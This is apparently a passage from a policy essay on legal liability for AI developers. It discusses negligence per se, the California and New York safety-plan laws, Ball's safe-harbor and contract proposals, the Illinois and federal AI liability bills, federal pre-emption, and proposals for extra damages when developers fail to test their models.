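A defendant's violation of a safety law can help the plaintiff more than compliance would help the defendant. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a court can treat the violation as proof of carelessness if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred and to protect people like the victim. In California, the violation creates a presumption of carelessness that the defendant can rebut.

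If the developer in the example had skipped the required tests, the patient would not need an expert to say that a careful company would have run them. She would still have to prove that the tests would have prevented her injury. Courts applying the doctrine can punish a company for breaking an outdated rule, but juries don't have to decide a technical question they are poorly equipped to answer. The EU's new product liability rules use a similar approach to presume that a product was defective.

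### Safety plans in California and New York

The two main state laws on advanced AI leave most of the safety standards to developers. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes much the same duty. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

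| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Private suits | Employees can sue over retaliation for reporting dangers | Act creates no private right to sue over violations |
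| Other legal duties and remedies | Preserved | Preserved |
| Usual deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |

A victim therefore cannot sue just because a developer broke its plan, but she can still sue for negligence and use the plan as evidence. Suppose the developer had promised not to give internet access to any model that can write computer worms, then gave one access during a test. The promise would show that the developer knew of the danger and considered the precaution practical.

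It is less clear whether breaking the promise would be negligence per se, and no court has settled the question. Both laws target catastrophes, using the same 50-person and $1 billion thresholds as their reporting rules. If the worm hurt only one patient, the developer would argue that the legislature had a different kind of harm in mind. In New York, the developer would add that the patient was trying to get around the clause on private suits. The patient could reply that both laws preserve other remedies.

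Plans can also help a plaintiff when the developer has kept its promises. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat falling short of industry standards as strong evidence of carelessness. If four leading developers promise outside testing before release and a fifth does not, a plaintiff can argue that the fifth fell short of the industry standard. Developers can remove trade secrets and security information from the published plan, but they must keep the full text for five years, so the plaintiff's lawyers can request it in discovery.

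The weakness of this approach is that a developer's lawyers will prefer vague promises, because plaintiffs can use specific ones against the developer. California requires a plan to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. New York's version is slightly better because it requires detail on how the developer "handles" each one. A legislature could address the problem by requiring developers to make minimum promises, such as outside testing for certain abilities.

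### Ball's case for a safe harbor

A safe harbor protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets set conditions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes one for developers that submit to private oversight. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. Developers could choose one to audit them every year. In exchange, nobody could bring a tort claim against a certified developer over a user's misuse of its model. The protection would not cover developers that were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

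Ball would keep ordinary liability for a model that escapes from a laboratory, but he objects to making developers liable for what their customers do. A power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but nobody sues it because a criminal used electricity. He argues that AI will be as fundamental as electricity, and that almost any misuse of a machine with human-level intelligence is foreseeable. He compares the developer to someone who finds a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence and sells the water, and asks whether the seller should be liable for everything the drinkers ever do.

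Negligence law would not go that far, because it would hold the seller liable only for failing to take reasonable care. An AI developer can also refuse a dangerous request or close an account, while a power company cannot tell what its customers use electricity for. Ball acknowledges that many of the protected industries are heavily regulated, so his comparison better supports replacing liability with regulation than simply dropping liability.

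His point about who gets sued is stronger. When a small company builds a careless product on a large developer's model, victims have a reason to sue the developer because it has more money. He also cites estimates that about half of the money awarded in tort litigation reaches victims, compared with 85% under a federal program that compensates people injured by vaccines. That comparison supports a compensation fund more than his own plan, under which some victims of misuse would get nothing from the developer.

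Companies could shop around for the most lenient private body. To discourage this, Ball would let the government revoke a body's license after serious misconduct, which would strip protection from every developer it had certified. But if one body had certified most of the industry, officials might not dare to revoke its license. And unless the revocation applied to past injuries, the people whose injuries exposed the problem would still have no claim.

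Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that even conditional protection weakens the incentive to do more than the rules require, and could freeze safety practices while they are still immature. One of Ball's own alternatives would do less damage. Certification would create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a victim could rebut, rather than grant immunity. He also suggests limiting full protection to smaller harms, such as those below $500 million.

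### Can contracts replace tort?

In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (Hyperdimensional, early 2025), Ball suggests that developers and business customers divide most risks by contract. AI systems representing each side could negotiate the terms, and a developer might accept more of the risk for a florist than for a hospital. In return, developers would be immune from tort claims.

Ball's contract system could work well between two businesses. But readers on Hyperdimensional objected that a stranger hurt by an AI system has no contract with its developer. One added that leaving the loss with the stranger is still a legal choice about who pays, and that the stranger is the person least able to make the system safer. Ball replied that contracts can provide for some outsiders and that injuries to people with no involvement are probably rare. The attack on Hugging Face and the shootings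 now before the courts make it harder to accept that such injuries are rare. Ball himself says his system would not suit catastrophes.

Readers also criticized his idea of giving a safe harbor to companies that follow industry standards. At present, a developer can cite such standards in its defense, but a jury can find them too weak. Under a safe harbor, companies with a financial interest in low standards could decide for themselves whether the standards are strong enough.

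### Which bills would change developers' liability?

In Illinois, two leading developers have backed opposing bills. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would protect developers from liability when their models kill or seriously injure 100 or more people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage, according to a Wired report quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). The protection would not apply if the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer would also have to publish a safety protocol and transparency reports, but it could satisfy these conditions by accepting the EU's safety requirements or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency, according to BillTrack50.

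This is close to the reverse of Ball's limit on full protection. A careless developer could owe full damages for injuring 99 people and nothing for injuring 100. Supporters could reply that lawsuits are poor at deterring the largest disasters because no company could pay for them. But a developer worth $100 billion could pay for a $20 billion disaster, and the legislation would remove its financial reason to take ordinary care to prevent one.

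Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic instead supported SB 3261. That bill would require safety plans and incident reports, and make developers liable if a model causes a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Experts told Fortune in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) lists no action after the bill went to the Senate's AI and Social Media panel on February 18.

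California has already extended liability for companion chatbots. SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, lets people injured by violations of its safety rules sue for at least $1,000 per violation. SB 813, a separate California bill that would have had private bodies certify AI developers, did not become law that year.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. This would end the dispute over whether software is a product. But Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that treating all AI as a product, or giving all of it immunity, would usually be unworkable because its uses and harms differ so much.

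Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead protect developers from liability when a professional, such as a doctor, relied on their system and made a mistake, provided the developers had published certain technical documents. This protection is more defensible than the Illinois shield because the patient could still sue the doctor, but a doctor who reads the documents may still be unable to spot an error. Both federal bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

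### What would federal pre-emption do to lawsuits?

Federal law can displace, or "pre-empt", state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The ban exempted laws that treat AI like other technology, so it would probably have allowed ordinary negligence claims.

President Trump renewed the effort in December 2025 with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot displace state law by itself, so the White House sent Congress recommendations in March 2026. They would stop states from penalizing developers when other people use the developers' models to break the law, but would keep general laws against fraud and harm to children. If Congress treated damages as a penalty, such a rule could end suits like those over the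 Florida State University shooting.

The wording would matter a great deal, because courts have often held that a ban on state "requirements" also covers duties enforced through tort suits, as the Supreme Court did for Roundup's label. Even a clause that explicitly preserves such suits may not protect them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court barred a claim that a car should have had an airbag, despite a clause preserving common-law liability, because the claim conflicted with a federal policy of letting carmakers choose between safety devices.

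Pre-emption could also weaken lawsuits without barring any. If Congress pre-empted SB 53 and the RAISE Act without replacing them, victims could still sue for negligence, but developers would no longer have to publish the plans that help prove it. Congress should therefore pre-empt state safety rules only if it replaces them with comparable federal ones, and it should state exactly which tort claims survive.

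Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which makes a broad ban with no federal safety standard less likely. Democrats who want federal safety rules may still have to accept some pre-emption in return, because most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and Trump can veto what passes. The AI LEAD Act would need a new Democratic sponsor, because Durbin is retiring.

### Extra damages for failing to look

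Ramakrishnan proposes extra damages against developers that fail to investigate dangers or hire independent evaluators, to counter the incentive to avoid creating evidence. These damages could also apply to a developer that failed to disclose a harmful incident.

The earlier example of a free safety test shows how large the extra damages must be. Skipping the test cost the developer an expected $2 million, and running it cost $6 million. If a court tripled the damages owed by a developer that had not tested, the two choices would cost the same, and any higher multiple would make testing cheaper. But if the developer's chance of having to pay were 1%, as in the malpractice estimate, instead of 10%, the multiple would have to exceed 30. Awards that large would raise the same constitutional objections as Weil's near-miss damages.

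Another limitation of extra damages for concealment is that a company pays them only if it loses a suit, and successful concealment prevents the suit. Whistleblowers can help expose concealment, and California law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks if they report dangers to the authorities. Once such an employee shows that reporting contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

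Ramakrishnan also proposes a way to deter companies that could not pay for a catastrophe. If a developer wrongfully caused one without having hired independent evaluators, its officers and directors would be personally liable. They could never cover a trillion-dollar loss, but they would risk losing their own money even if the company was certain to go bankrupt. The law would have to stop the company or its insurers from paying on their behalf, or personal liability would be a much weaker deterrent.

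He would also increase the penalties after a catastrophe if a comparable developer had used a precaution that might have prevented it. This would help where the whole industry is lax, because one careful company could raise the standard for the rest. But the rule could make an expensive precaution nearly compulsory before anyone knew whether it worked, and companies might keep their best methods secret to avoid setting a standard for themselves. Published safety plans would make this secrecy harder.

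Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough, so he also wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks, and to empower independent bodies to check their work. Lawmakers could combine this with the extra damages he proposes by requiring outside tests and tripling the damages a developer owes if it skips them.
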